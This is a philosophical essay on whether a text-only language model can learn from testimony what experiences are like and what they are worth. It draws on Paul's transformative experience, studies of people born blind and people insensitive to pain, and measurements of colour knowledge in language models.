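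Faulkner extends this to morality with another of Hills's cases. Ron wants to kill a woman and refrains only because his rabbi tells him it would be wrong. Faulkner says that even if Ron learned to reason correctly about killing, he might still care only about obeying the rabbi. Full moral knowledge therefore includes being moved by the right reasons, which is part of a person's outlook and can't be acquired just by accepting someone else's verdict. If judging beauty requires having seen the object, aesthetic knowledge depends on a point of view too.

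An everyday example makes trouble for Faulkner's condition. If a friend says that she has a headache, we can surely know it on her word. But her ground for saying so is the pain, and she cannot put that into words that would let us know about the headache at first hand. Either the condition is too strict, or nobody ever knows about another person's headache simply by trusting them, which is hard to believe. Still, Faulkner describes well the grounds that listeners do not receive along with the truth. These grounds differ from case to case. Eleanor's friend can lay out her reasons in full, and Eleanor may come to see their force for herself, while the mother has only a feeling that she remembers.

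### Where the shortfall lies, and whether a text-only model shares it

Two people can read the same birth story and get quite different things from it. A reader who has given birth may recognise every stage, while a teenage boy may learn only that it hurts, comes in waves and takes hours. Since the words are identical, the difference must come from what each reader brings. The text's limits matter too, because a text that contained the feeling itself would not need readers to bring anything. But for people, the reader's experience is usually the more useful explanation of where testimony falls short, since it determines how much they can get from a given text.

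A text-only model without experiences has nothing of its own to draw on, so this gap is wider for the model than for any of the people in these examples. Every human reader of a birth story has felt some pain.

A text-only model's lack of perceptual experience also affects its beliefs about beauty. On Budd's account, people can understand the claim that an unseen painting is graceful because they have seen other graceful things. The model would have to use "graceful" entirely on other people's authority. If such deference is possible, the model can still hold the true belief that the painting is graceful.

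Poems and novels are an exception, because a model trained on text receives the work itself as well as the critics' verdicts on it. This satisfies Wollheim's rule only if processing tokens can count as experiencing a work, which it probably can't for a poem that depends on its sound. But the model might meet Hopkins's other rule, which requires a grasp of what makes the work good. It could point to an image in the third line that changes the sense of the first, even if no critic had noticed this before.

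A rule about whose judgement to rely on governs which beliefs people ought to form, so it does not limit what texts contain or what a reader could learn from them. If Hopkins's rule applied to a model, the model should usually suspend judgement about paintings and report what critics think. When someone asks it which of two exhibitions to visit, it is in much the same position as the filmgoer, and the rule would no longer apply. It also seems odd for a model to say "*Guernica* is harrowing" without having seen the painting, since a reader might take the remark as a first-hand response. The model could prevent this by naming the critics, without knowing anything more about the painting.

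A text-only model is likely to fall least short in morality, at least by Hills's standard. A person can exercise every ability on her list in writing, and the list doesn't mention the senses. Sliwa's warning about controversy also applies to the model, because its training text contains both sides of the argument about meat. The model cannot simply believe whatever it reads, so it has to weigh the reasons, as Hills wants Eleanor to do.

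Sliwa later objected, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, that Hills's list cannot explain why first-personal experience matters for moral understanding. A case that Hills takes from Karen Jones suggests how it might matter. Peter sincerely opposed sexism but was bad at spotting subtler examples, and he often could not see why the women he knew called a particular man sexist. Jones thought he should have taken their word for it. The women had presumably experienced such behaviour, and Peter had not. A language model has not either, but it has read far more accounts of it than Peter ever heard, many of them with explanations. If it could identify new examples as reliably as the women could, that judgement would not require the experience. It would still know how such treatment feels only from other people's accounts, as the teenage boy knows about labour.

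## Choosing to become a vampire: what a life is like before one has lived it

Not knowing how labour feels matters less to a teenage boy than to a woman who is deciding whether to have a child and wants to choose by thinking about what her life would then be like. L. A. Paul argues that nobody can choose rationally in this way. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her book *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) introduces the problem by imagining a one-time offer of a painless bite that would turn a person into a vampire for ever. The new vampire would gain great strength and new senses, but would have to avoid sunlight and drink blood from cows and chickens. All the person's friends have already accepted the offer. They love their new lives, but they say that only a vampire can know what being one is like.

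A careful chooser would want to compare life as a vampire with her present life, but she cannot imagine being a vampire. She could go by what her friends who have become vampires say, but Paul finds their enthusiasm suspect because they now have the preferences of vampires, not humans.

### Experiences that teach and experiences that change

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if having it teaches someone what it is like and nothing else could have. Mary's first sight of red is an example, and so is a first taste of durian. Someone who has eaten pineapple but never durian cannot choose between them for breakfast by which taste she prefers, but little depends on the choice, so she may as well toss a coin.

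An experience is personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be the person who has it, perhaps by replacing the preferences she cares about most. Becoming a vampire would be both epistemically and personally transformative. Paul thinks that having a first child usually is too, and uses it as her main real example. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), she points to the sight and touch of one's own newborn, the exhaustion, and the hormonal changes in both parents, none of which comes with babysitting a niece.

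Paul adds that Mary cannot know whether seeing red will delight or terrify her, because she does not know how it looks. Even if someone told her that she would feel joy, she would not know what that joy would be like or how intense it would be. Similarly, a person without children cannot know what being a parent will feel like.

Paul objects only to the modern advice to decide whether to have children by looking inward and imagining what parenthood would be like. On her view, someone who chooses to remain childless in this way is no more rational than someone who chooses to have a child. She does not claim that having children is a mistake, or that no grounds for the decision could be rational. People once had children for other reasons, such as needing an heir or more help on the farm.

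### The blank in the calculation

In standard decision theory, a rational person chooses the act with the highest expected value. She lists the possible outcomes of each act, multiplies the value of each outcome to her by its probability, and adds up the results. For an act *a* and possible states of the world *s*:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

P is the probability of the state if she performs the act, and U is the outcome's value to her, also called its utility.

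Suppose a woman is deciding whether to apply to adopt a child, and her application has a 50% chance of success. Let her present life count as 0, so that not applying is worth 0 and a failed application, which leaves her life as it is, is also worth 0. Let V be the value to her of being a parent. Then

EU(apply) = 0.5 × V + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5V

She should apply if V is positive and not if it is negative. But V depends largely on what being a parent would be like for her, and she has never been one.

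Some decision rules can be used without estimating probabilities. In an unfamiliar restaurant, a cautious diner can compare the worst that could happen with each dish and order the plain steak, while a bold one can compare the best and order the octopus. Paul points out that people using these rules still have to assign values to the outcomes. The diner can judge how bad a bad dinner would be because she has eaten good and bad seafood before, but the woman who may adopt cannot judge how good or bad parenthood would be.

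Her difficulty arises only if she is supposed to reason her way to a decision. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, explains that some theorists use decision theory only to evaluate the act a person chooses. On their view, someone who takes an umbrella to dress like Mary Poppins is perfectly rational as long as taking it has the highest expected value. This removes the conflict with the theory but doesn't help the woman decide.

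### Putting probabilities on the unknown value

Decision theory deals with uncertainty, so one natural reply is to treat V as one more thing the woman is uncertain about. Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, proposes that she divide the state "my application succeeds" into several, one for each value that parenthood might have for her. She only needs to say how likely parenthood is to be worth 10, without knowing what sort of experience would make it worth that much.

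Pettigrew's later paper has a simplified example in which the possible values are −12, 3 and 10. If the woman has no idea which is right and gives each a probability of one third, then

EU(apply) = 0.5 × (⅓ × −12 + ⅓ × 3 + ⅓ × 10) ≈ 0.17

This is just above 0, so she should apply. But she picked the probabilities without any evidence, so this answer doesn't deserve much trust. The obvious place to look for evidence is among people who are already parents.

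### Asking people who have done it

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that knowing what an experience is like differs from knowing how good or bad it is. Few people know what a year of solitary confinement is like, but anyone can judge that it would be terrible. In their main example, a funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet gives visitors an extremely rare experience. Thousands of people have been inside, all of them greatly valued the experience, and entry is free. Mary, who has no idea what happens inside, still has excellent reason to go in.

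Reports about parenthood vary more. In Pettigrew's example, 30% of parents value it at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10. If the woman uses these percentages as her own probabilities, the expected value of applying is 0.5 × (−3.6 + 1.8 + 1), or −0.4, so she should not apply.

A woman deciding whether to have a child might doubt whether parents are reliable judges of parenthood. Harman (2015) argues in *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* that she can rationally decide by relying on testimony, but considers the objection that parents are swayed by being glad their children exist. A father may be unable to wish his daughter away and so call parenthood the best thing he ever did, even if his life became harder and less happy. Surveys that ask people about their current mood or satisfaction may partly avoid this problem. Paul cites several that found parents were no happier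 than other people, or less happy, though she calls the results mixed and controversial.

The woman may also differ from the average parent. Suppose she is unusually calm, and only 10% of calm parents value parenthood at −12, while 60% value it at 3 and 30% at 10. The same calculation now strongly favours applying:

| Whose experience she goes by | Chance of −12 | Chance of 3 | Chance of 10 | Expected value of applying |
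|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's (equal chances) | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0.17 |
| All parents | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Calm parents | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Even odds on which group she resembles | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Sarah Moss has used this dependence on the choice of group to defend Paul's conclusion. As Pettigrew reports it, her argument is that a momentous decision requires knowledge, and survey probabilities don't amount to knowledge if a person cannot rule out that the figures differ for another group she belongs to. Pettigrew answers that the woman doesn't have to rule out the other groups, because she can include her uncertainty about them in the calculation, as in the last row of the table. He also notes that a doctor who relies on drug trial results faces the same problem when choosing a treatment for somebody else. Moss may have found a real weakness in decisions that rely on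 statistics, but it has nothing to do with not knowing what an experience is like.

### Two ways of knowing what it is like

Cath (2022), in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, looks for the mistake earlier in Paul's reasoning, in the two premises that lead to the unknown V:

1. People can know what an experience is like only if they have had it.
2. People can estimate the value to them of what an experience is like only if they know what it is like.

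The conclusion follows only if "know what it is like" means the same thing in both premises. If it means gold-standard knowledge, which comes from having the experience oneself, the first premise is true by definition but the second is doubtful. If silver- or bronze-standard knowledge is enough, the second premise is easier to accept but the first is false, because people can get such knowledge from similar experiences or from books.

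Paul might reply that only gold-standard knowledge allows a reasonable estimate of the value. Cath answers with the example of Stephanie, who has spent many holidays on the Isle of Skye and is wondering whether to go again. Paul allows that she can decide by imagining another holiday there, although what she imagines will be much thinner than the real thing. The parent of an eight-year-old likewise remembers only imperfectly what having a newborn was like. Cath argues that if imperfect imagining is good enough for these people, it could also be good enough for someone who has never had a child but has loved and cared for a younger brother.

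This is convincing for parenthood, since most of what it involves is familiar. Paul could say that its value depends on the special love parents feel, but people without children have usually loved someone. Cath grants that Paul's argument works better for a saxophonist born blind who is offered an operation to give him sight. Nothing he has heard or touched is enough like seeing for him to imagine a sunset.

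A text-only model without experiences is in the saxophonist's position for every experience, so it would have to learn the value of parenthood entirely from what people report.

### Whose choice is it?

Paul accepts that the woman can put probabilities on V and take them from other people, but objects that the woman would then no longer be choosing from her own point of view. In a passage of her book that Pettigrew quotes, Paul says that people who must give up that point of view to be rational face a future decided by "Big Data or Big Morality". She imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy, and finds it bizarre that Sally would decide against having one just because, according to the statistics, childless people do better.

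Pettigrew replies that Sally would be using other people's answers as evidence about herself. If she learned that the parents in the survey disagreed with her about everything else, she would stop relying on them, while someone who was merely following the majority would have no reason to stop. Dougherty and colleagues add that a decision can be first-personal because the chooser imagines herself having the experience or because she aims to satisfy her own desires. Relying on reports replaces only the imagining, so someone who enters the Mystery Closet because everybody liked it is still trying to satisfy her own desires.

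I think these replies answer the objection about Big Data. A person who takes up running because studies suggest it will help her sleep is still deciding for herself. But the replies assume that the woman has one set of desires for the decision to satisfy, and personal transformation puts that in doubt.

Paul (2019) makes this point central to her case in *Reply to Symposiasts*. She says that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems content afterwards, but that this is no reason to have one. Satisfied vampires tell the chooser how much vampires enjoy being vampires, but she isn't a vampire yet. Even if their reports were perfectly accurate, she would still have to decide whether to go by the values she has now or those she would acquire.

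Numbers can make the conflict precise. Suppose the woman's application is certain to succeed. By her present values life as a parent is worth −2, because she would see less of her friends, but once she is a parent she will value it at 6. If she stays childless, her values will not change and her life will still be worth 0. Pettigrew suggests that she combine the values she has at different times, giving each a weight. If *w* is the weight of her future values and 1 − *w* that of her present ones, then

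U(parenthood) = (1 − w) × (−2) + w × 6 = 8w − 2

She should adopt if *w* is more than a quarter. She could in principle find out everything else in the formula from others, but she has to decide on *w* herself. Pettigrew sees no easy rule for choosing it. A left-wing voter may reasonably give little weight to the right-wing views she might hold in thirty years. But someone who rejects parenthood only because parents care about different things seems too attached to the values she happens to have.

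Paul argues that people should treat the choice as one about discovery. They can rationally become parents if they want to find out who they will become, or stay childless if they prefer to remain who they are. Bykvist (2015), a review of the book, describes discovery as valuable whether the experience itself is good or bad. But the value of discovery is hard to accept as a complete guide to the choice. A year in solitary confinement would reveal a great deal, but hardly anyone would choose it for that reason, and people know to avoid it because of what prisoners have reported. Paul also says that people should listen to research on what makes them happy. So the wish to discover a new self can be one consideration, but the chooser still needs an estimate of how that self will fare.

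By 2019 Paul also describes authenticity differently, as choosing with the awareness that one is deciding what kind of person to be. She writes that authentic parents do not base their choice on already knowing what parenthood will be like. So a person can choose authentically, in this sense, without the knowledge that only experience can give.

### A learner that has read every parent's story

A text-only model may have been trained on millions of accounts by parents. If the woman described herself to it at length, it could compare her with the parents most like her and estimate V. Its estimate might well be better than hers. Cath mentions an analysis of many studies which found that people are poor judges of how happy an experience will make them, whether or not the experience is transformative. The model would have to allow for its sources not being a random sample. Parents who write about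 parenthood may be unusually delighted or unusually desperate, and many will be too glad of their children to compare their lives fairly with life without them. Careful surveys, which the model can also use, would help to correct for this.

Paul concedes that, in principle, an estimate of this kind can come from someone else. In her 2015 paper she imagines an exact physical duplicate of the chooser who has a child and then tells the chooser what value to put on having one. Paul says the chooser could then use decision theory. She dismisses the case as science fiction, and the model would be a very rough substitute for the duplicate. In a footnote, she adds that even the duplicate probably could not tell the chooser what having a child is like. On her account, then, words can pass on the value of an experience without passing on what it is like.

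This supports the second-hand argument for one important class of truths. A model can learn from embodied people how good or bad an experience was for different people, and use this to predict how a choice will turn out. It would still lack knowledge of what the experience is like, which Paul says the chooser also lacks. Whether that counts as missing information depends on whether Mary, in her room, lacks a fact or only acquaintance or an ability. In either case, the model could still predict the outcome accurately.

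More reading could not remove the need to choose for oneself. Someone has to decide how much the woman's future values should count against her present ones, and if the life is hers, she should. Her mother, who has raised three children and knows exactly what it is like, has no better claim to decide for her than a model that advises her, so the model's lack of a body makes no difference here.

Paul gives another reason for wanting to know what a life will be like. A choice this large has drawbacks, and a person who knows the life she is choosing can understand why they are worth bearing. If doctors give a blind man sight, he may find his way around less well than before, and his family may treat him differently. Someone can tell him that green will be his favourite colour, but this will not teach him what seeing green is like. He may have to see green before he can appreciate why the drawbacks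 are worth bearing. A text-only model could correctly predict that the operation will be worth it, also without being able to appreciate why.

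## People born blind who know colours, and people who have never felt pain

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke told of a studious blind man who had consulted books and friends to find out what the names of colours meant. The man announced that he understood "scarlet", and when a friend asked what it was, he said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke concluded that words alone cannot teach anyone what a colour word stands for. The blind man's comparison makes some sense, since scarlet is striking to the eye much as a trumpet is to the ear, but it would not help anyone pick out a scarlet object.

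The neuroscientist Marina Bedny's research group has found that blind people often miss arbitrary facts about colour but understand a good deal about why things have the colours they do. This is nearly the reverse of the view that has come down from Locke, which Bedny describes in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021). On that view, a blind person can learn the arbitrary fact that marigolds are yellow but will miss any deeper understanding of colour.

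People born blind are closer to a text-only model than Mary or the colour-blind players in Collins's imitation games are, because they have never seen any colour, not even grey. For pain, the closest human cases are people with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition in which injuries do not hurt.

### Sorting animals into piles

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults who had been blind from birth, 20 sighted adults in the laboratory and 35 more online. They chose animals because each kind has a characteristic size, shape, skin texture and colour. Touch could in principle reveal all of these except colour, but people usually learn them by sight when the animal is large. Using cards with animals' names in Braille or print, participants ranked some animals by size and height and sorted 30 animals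 into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour.

The groups agreed on a lot. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones ranked elephants as bigger than rhinos. They differed on finer distinctions, and only the sighted participants consistently ranked bears above cows.

For every pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put the two in the same pile. They then correlated the two groups' results, so that 1 would mean the same ranking of pairs and 0 no relation. The correlation was far lower for colour than for shape and texture. Sighted people made a white pile of polar bear, sheep and swan, and a pink one of pig and flamingo, but the blind group's sortings showed no such piles.

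Locke might seem to have been right, at least about colour. But Kim and colleagues also tested an obvious theory of how blind people learn what things look like, which is that they remember what sighted people tell them. If so, they should know most about the features that sighted people find easiest to describe. The researchers therefore asked the sighted participants to label their piles, and calculated how likely two labels for the same animal were to use the same word. If there are N words in all and the *i*th word occurs nᵢ times, the measure is

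D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

Suppose seven people call flamingos "pink" and three call them "red". Then D = (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9), or about 0.53. The results ran in the opposite direction from the theory:

| Feature | How consistently sighted people named it (D) | Correlation between blind and sighted groups' piles |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

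Blind and sighted people differed most on colour, the easiest feature to put into words. Shape was the feature blind people knew best, even though sighted people's labels for it were long, vague and inconsistent.

Kim and colleagues explain this by inference from the kind of animal. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds, and that birds have wings and feathers, can work out much of what an ostrich looks like without hearing a description. The participants' answers fit this explanation. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. More than half said that sharks have scales, as fish do, while three-quarters of the sighted group said skin. Sharks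 do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so more blind than sighted participants answered correctly.

Knowing what kind of thing something is gives little help in inferring its colour. Polar bears, sheep and swans are all white, but nothing about being a bear, a sheep or a bird explains why.

Locke had another explanation, which Kim and colleagues say they cannot fully rule out. He thought a blind man could learn a statue's shape from a description, but not its colour, because he knew shapes by touch. A sighted person who hears that polar bears are white can connect "white" with a colour they remember seeing, while a blind person can only connect it with other words. The blind person might then easily forget the fact or not use it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes an earlier study in which most blind participants accurately named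 the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups.

Contrary to Locke, even young blind children know something about colour. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied Kelli, a blind four-year-old. She knew that only eyes can detect colours, that milk is white and that grass is green.

### Inference or associations in speech?

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, replied that Kim and colleagues had been too quick to set aside what people learn from language itself. They used computer programs that learn words by predicting which other words appear nearby, and measured, for example, how close the programs placed "shark" to "skin" and to "feathers". The programs had no mechanism for reasoning, yet their similarities between animals correlated with both blind and sighted people's judgments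 of shape, texture and colour. The programs captured colour much less well than shape, as the blind participants had. Lewis and colleagues also asked how blind people learn that an ostrich is a bird, and found that the programs had learned much of this kind of classification from word patterns too.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) replied in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* that they had never doubted the importance of language and disputed only how people learn from it. Someone who hears that "florbs" are birds can infer at once that florbs have wings, without hearing "florbs" and "wings" together many times. On every feature, blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than with the program, which also made mistakes that no person made, such as attributing feathers to goldfish.

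The group later looked for knowledge that people were unlikely to have memorised. Trott describes their 2021 study of 20 blind and 19 sighted adults in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*. Kim and colleagues asked participants for a common colour of various objects, and then how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour. Blind participants agreed much less about particular colours. Only half of them called bananas yellow, whereas every sighted participant did. But both groups judged that two bananas or two stop signs are more likely to match in colour than two cars. Some blind participants thought that polar bears are black so that they can absorb heat. They were wrong about the fur, although the skin beneath it is black, but absorbing heat is a sensible reason for an Arctic animal to be dark.

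The researchers repeated the questions about matching colours, this time using invented objects, and the answers followed nearly the same pattern in both groups. Nobody could have heard what colour these objects were, so the result is good evidence that blind people reason about colour in addition to remembering what others say. It is not decisive, because a program that had learned how people talk about natural and manufactured things might extend the pattern to new ones.

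Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) compared people with a program directly in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. They asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. In each pair, having many colours would help only one object serve its purpose. The average blind participant's estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for the average sighted participant. Both groups estimated more colours for the objects that colour would help, by about the same margin. When asked about the fairy-tale book, a sighted participant mentioned the ones at home, while a blind participant said that "colors grab a kid's attention".

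A version of GPT-4 that Hauptman and colleagues describe as trained only on text also estimated more colours for objects that colour would make more useful. Its estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of each group. In explaining its answer about instruction manuals, it referred to "most I've seen", though it had never seen one. The model could have learned from phrases such as "colourful picture book" or from written explanations of why children like bright pages. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether it has something like their participants' understanding of why objects are colourful, or only a much larger memory.

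Some knowledge of colour probably comes from associations in speech. Many people born blind associate red with heat and blue with cold, and *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) found these links in the statistics of how people use the words. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do, which suggests that sight strengthens the association.

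The two explanations are compatible. A blind person may learn from repeated talk that ostriches are birds and then infer that they have feathers. Both sides trace the knowledge to language, which matters more for the second-hand argument. The studies support that argument for many truths about appearance, including some that nobody stated outright. They also show that a learner may work out why something has its colour more easily than which colour it has.

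These experiments show that colour words carry substantial meaning when used by people who have never seen. They do not settle what Mary lacks, because the blind participants could have matched the sighted ones on every task without knowing how yellow looks.

### Judging a pain one has never had

*Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared 12 people who have congenital insensitivity to pain with people who feel pain normally. According to *Misery and Empathy* (Neurocritic, 2006), a blog post that quotes the paper at length, the researchers confirmed the condition by pricking and pinching the patients and applying temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius. The patients showed no discomfort and did not pull away.

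The participants then judged other people's pain in three ways. In a questionnaire, they rated from 1 to 10 how much events such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller would hurt someone. They also judged pain from facial expressions. Finally, they judged it from video clips of accidents, including a skateboarder landing on his back and a gymnast falling from a bar. The clips did not include the victims' faces or cries.

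Patients rated the described injuries much as the other participants did and were about as ready to see pain in a face. But they gave the clips lower and more varied ratings, and found the clips less upsetting.

So people can learn which events hurt, and roughly how much, without having been hurt that way. This supports the second-hand argument, because the questionnaire is the test closest to what a text-only model receives. With only 12 patients, however, the study could have missed a modest difference. The phrase "without a painkiller" in the questionnaire also gave the patients a strong hint, and everybody has heard people talk about the dentist.

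Viewers of a clip of a fall aren't told how much it hurt, so they have to judge the pain from the speed, the angle and the part of the body that lands first. People who feel pain can compare the fall with their own. The patients have also fallen, but without pain, so their low ratings may come partly from misleading experience and not just from a lack of experience. A text-only model has never fallen, so it has no painless falls to mislead it and no painful ones to draw on.

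Patients who scored higher on a general test of emotional empathy gave higher ratings to both the faces and the clips, but empathy made no such difference in the comparison group. Danziger and colleagues conclude that patients can make up for the missing experience if they are empathetic enough. A 2009 brain-imaging study by Danziger and two other colleagues fits this idea. According to the British Psychological Society, patients with higher empathy scores showed more activity during such clips in brain regions that people use to take someone else's perspective.

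These patients can still be frightened or sad, and some may know pain of a kind. *Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Wheeler, Lee and colleagues, 2015) reports a patient who had pain from nerve damage despite the condition. In Cath's terms, most patients could perhaps reach a poor silver standard for the pain of a burn by starting from other unpleasant feelings. Their judgements of pain therefore show how people judge it without the usual experience of injury, but not how a thinker who had never had an unpleasant feeling would judge it.

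### Avoiding injury without pain

Patients who rate a described burn as accurately as anyone else may still not notice that their own hand is burning. All five patients in *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* had injured themselves many times. Three had lost the tip of their tongue in childhood, and three had broken arms or legs. *Congenital insensitivity to pain associated with PRDM12 mutation* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes two infants with damaged tongues and lips and ulcers on the surface of their eyes.

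A baby with this condition has neither pain nor anyone's explanation of danger to guide it, so injuries this early do not show that knowledge fails to protect people. An older child is a better test. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl whose parents first became concerned when, at six months, she bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress. She later rubbed her feet raw while learning to walk with a push-along toy. By five, she had stopped biting her fingers because people had "taught and reasoned with" her. She could also use other signs of injury, and the sight of blood upset her.

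So words did replace some of what people learn from pain. But at age four she had also broken a bone in her foot. Because the foot was red and she was not in pain, doctors mistook the injury for a skin infection, and weeks passed before anyone X-rayed it. No amount of teaching about fractures could have let her know that this bone was broken, because no book contains current information about her own body.

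This suggests that people avoid injury because they feel pain at the time, not because they know what pain is like. People with advanced diabetes can lose the feeling in their feet after decades of ordinary pain. They know what it is like to step on a nail, but they can still walk on one without noticing. Someone who had never felt pain, on the other hand, might avoid many injuries if a device warned them in time.

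The surgeon Paul Brand tried to build such a device for leprosy patients, whose hands and feet had gone numb. As he and Philip Yancey recount in *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants* (1993), his team fitted gloves and shoes with pressure sensors that set off a warning sound or light. Patients often ignored the warnings when they wanted to finish what they were doing. The team then replaced the sounds and lights with electric shocks to a part of the body that could still feel, and some patients switched the device off before a risky task and on again afterwards. Brand concluded that a warning has to hurt and has to be out of the person's control.

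Brand's patients had the information but did not act on it, which suggests that pain protects people partly because it is hard to ignore. Of the five things the cook may gain from a burn, acquaintance with the pain while it lasts therefore matters a great deal to action. But the experience may matter because it compels people to act, and a machine could be compelled to act without feeling anything. For example, engineers can build a robot that always drops whatever is crushing its hand. A text-only model has no body to protect, so lacking pain does not put it at this disadvantage until someone connects it to a body.

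### One missing sense is not all of them

Blind people's success with colour shows that a person can do without sight for many purposes, but the blind participants all had other ways of learning about the world. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) shows how much touch can matter. Asked to convey words by silent gesture, blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large to handle, but just as often for things like bananas, which they had held and peeled. Hearing can help a blind person even with colour, somewhat as Mary's greys helped her. Someone who has heard similar and different notes has some idea of what it means to say that orange resembles red.

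Blind people also have human brains, which may be ready to organise the world in certain ways before anyone describes it to them. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that people born blind compare birds and mammals somewhat differently from sighted people, yet their brains show much the same specialisation for living things. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* mentions a study in which blind adults' brains responded differently to words for things they could not perceive, such as "rainbow", than to abstract words, such as "freedom". A language model starts without a brain prepared in this way, though it reads far more than any person could.

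Blind people and people who feel no pain also learn by talking to people who can answer them, as Collins did among the physicists. A blind child can ask why the sky is blue, be teased for calling a polar bear black, and hear "red" from someone standing beside a hot stove. The participants in the animal study may have had more of these conversations than most, since the researchers recruited them at a convention of the National Federation of the Blind and they averaged more than 15 years of education. The people who feel no pain grew up among others who winced, complained and warned them.

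Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, earned a university degree and wrote books that mention colours and sounds. But she had seen and heard for her first 19 months, and she kept her other senses. When she was six, her teacher, Anne Sullivan, began to spell words into her hand. For about a month Keller copied the finger movements without realising that they stood for anything. By her own account, she understood when Sullivan held one of her hands under a pump and spelled "water" into the other.

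## Colour learned by models from text alone

Unlike Keller at the pump, a text-only model never receives a word and a sensation together. It may still learn which colours resemble which, because the way people write about colours reflects how the colours look to them. Researchers can measure how much a model has learned about these resemblances.

### Comparing two colour spaces

The measurement needs a map of how colours look to people. The usual choice is CIELAB, a standard colour space that gives every colour three coordinates: L for lightness, a for its place between green and red, and b for its place between blue and yellow. Its designers chose the coordinates so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look:

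distance = √((L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²)

To get the model's data for the comparison, researchers give it a sentence containing the word "red" and record its internal state, a long list of numbers. They do the same for other colour words and calculate the distance between each pair of lists. They can then check whether words for similar colours produce similar states.

The table compares red, orange and blue. The CIELAB distances are between the standard screen versions of these colours, and the model's distances are invented for the example.

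| Pair | CIELAB distance | Rank | Distance in the model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red and orange | 61 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| red and blue | 176 | 2 | 0.35 | 3 |
| orange and blue | 199 | 3 | 0.30 | 2 |

The two sets of distances have different units, so researchers often compare only their ranks. One common measure is Spearman's correlation. If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs, then

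ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here the ranks differ by 0, 1 and 1, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. A value of 1 would mean the two orders match, and −1 would mean one is the reverse of the other. With only three pairs, a random order would reach 0.5 or more half the time, so real studies use more colours; twenty colours give 190 pairs.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues compared CIELAB with the internal states of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three early language models that learned from text by filling in missing words or spotting replaced ones. They compared distances and also looked for a simple rule for converting a model's states into CIELAB coordinates. According to Williams, both methods showed a modest match that was unlikely to be chance. The match was better for warm colours than for cool ones. *Perceptual Structure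 in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023) found much less agreement for richer and more subjective descriptions of colours than for plain colour words.

### Naming colours from a few examples

A match between distances does not show that a model can use them. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, therefore asked models to name colours. The models could read only text, so each colour appeared as an RGB code, three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue light in a screen colour. The prompt contained 63 codes with their names, six for basic colours and 57 for colours close to a single colour, such as red. The model then had to name codes from elsewhere in the colour space, such as the one for navy blue.

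Tables of colour names and codes are common on the web, so a model might have memorised the answers. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space, so that "red" was paired with another colour's code but the relations between colours stayed the same. They compare this to being lost in the woods, where someone who is told that east is north will infer that west is south. In a third version, they shuffled the names at random, which destroyed the relations as well as the original pairings.

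GPT-3, the largest model tested, gave an acceptable first answer for 23% of colours in the true world, 21% in the rotated worlds and 11% in the random one. The scoring was generous enough to count "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red", which probably explains why the random score was not lower. The largest version of the older GPT-2 scored only 10% even in the true world. GPT-3's mistakes were often near misses, such as "wine" for dark red.

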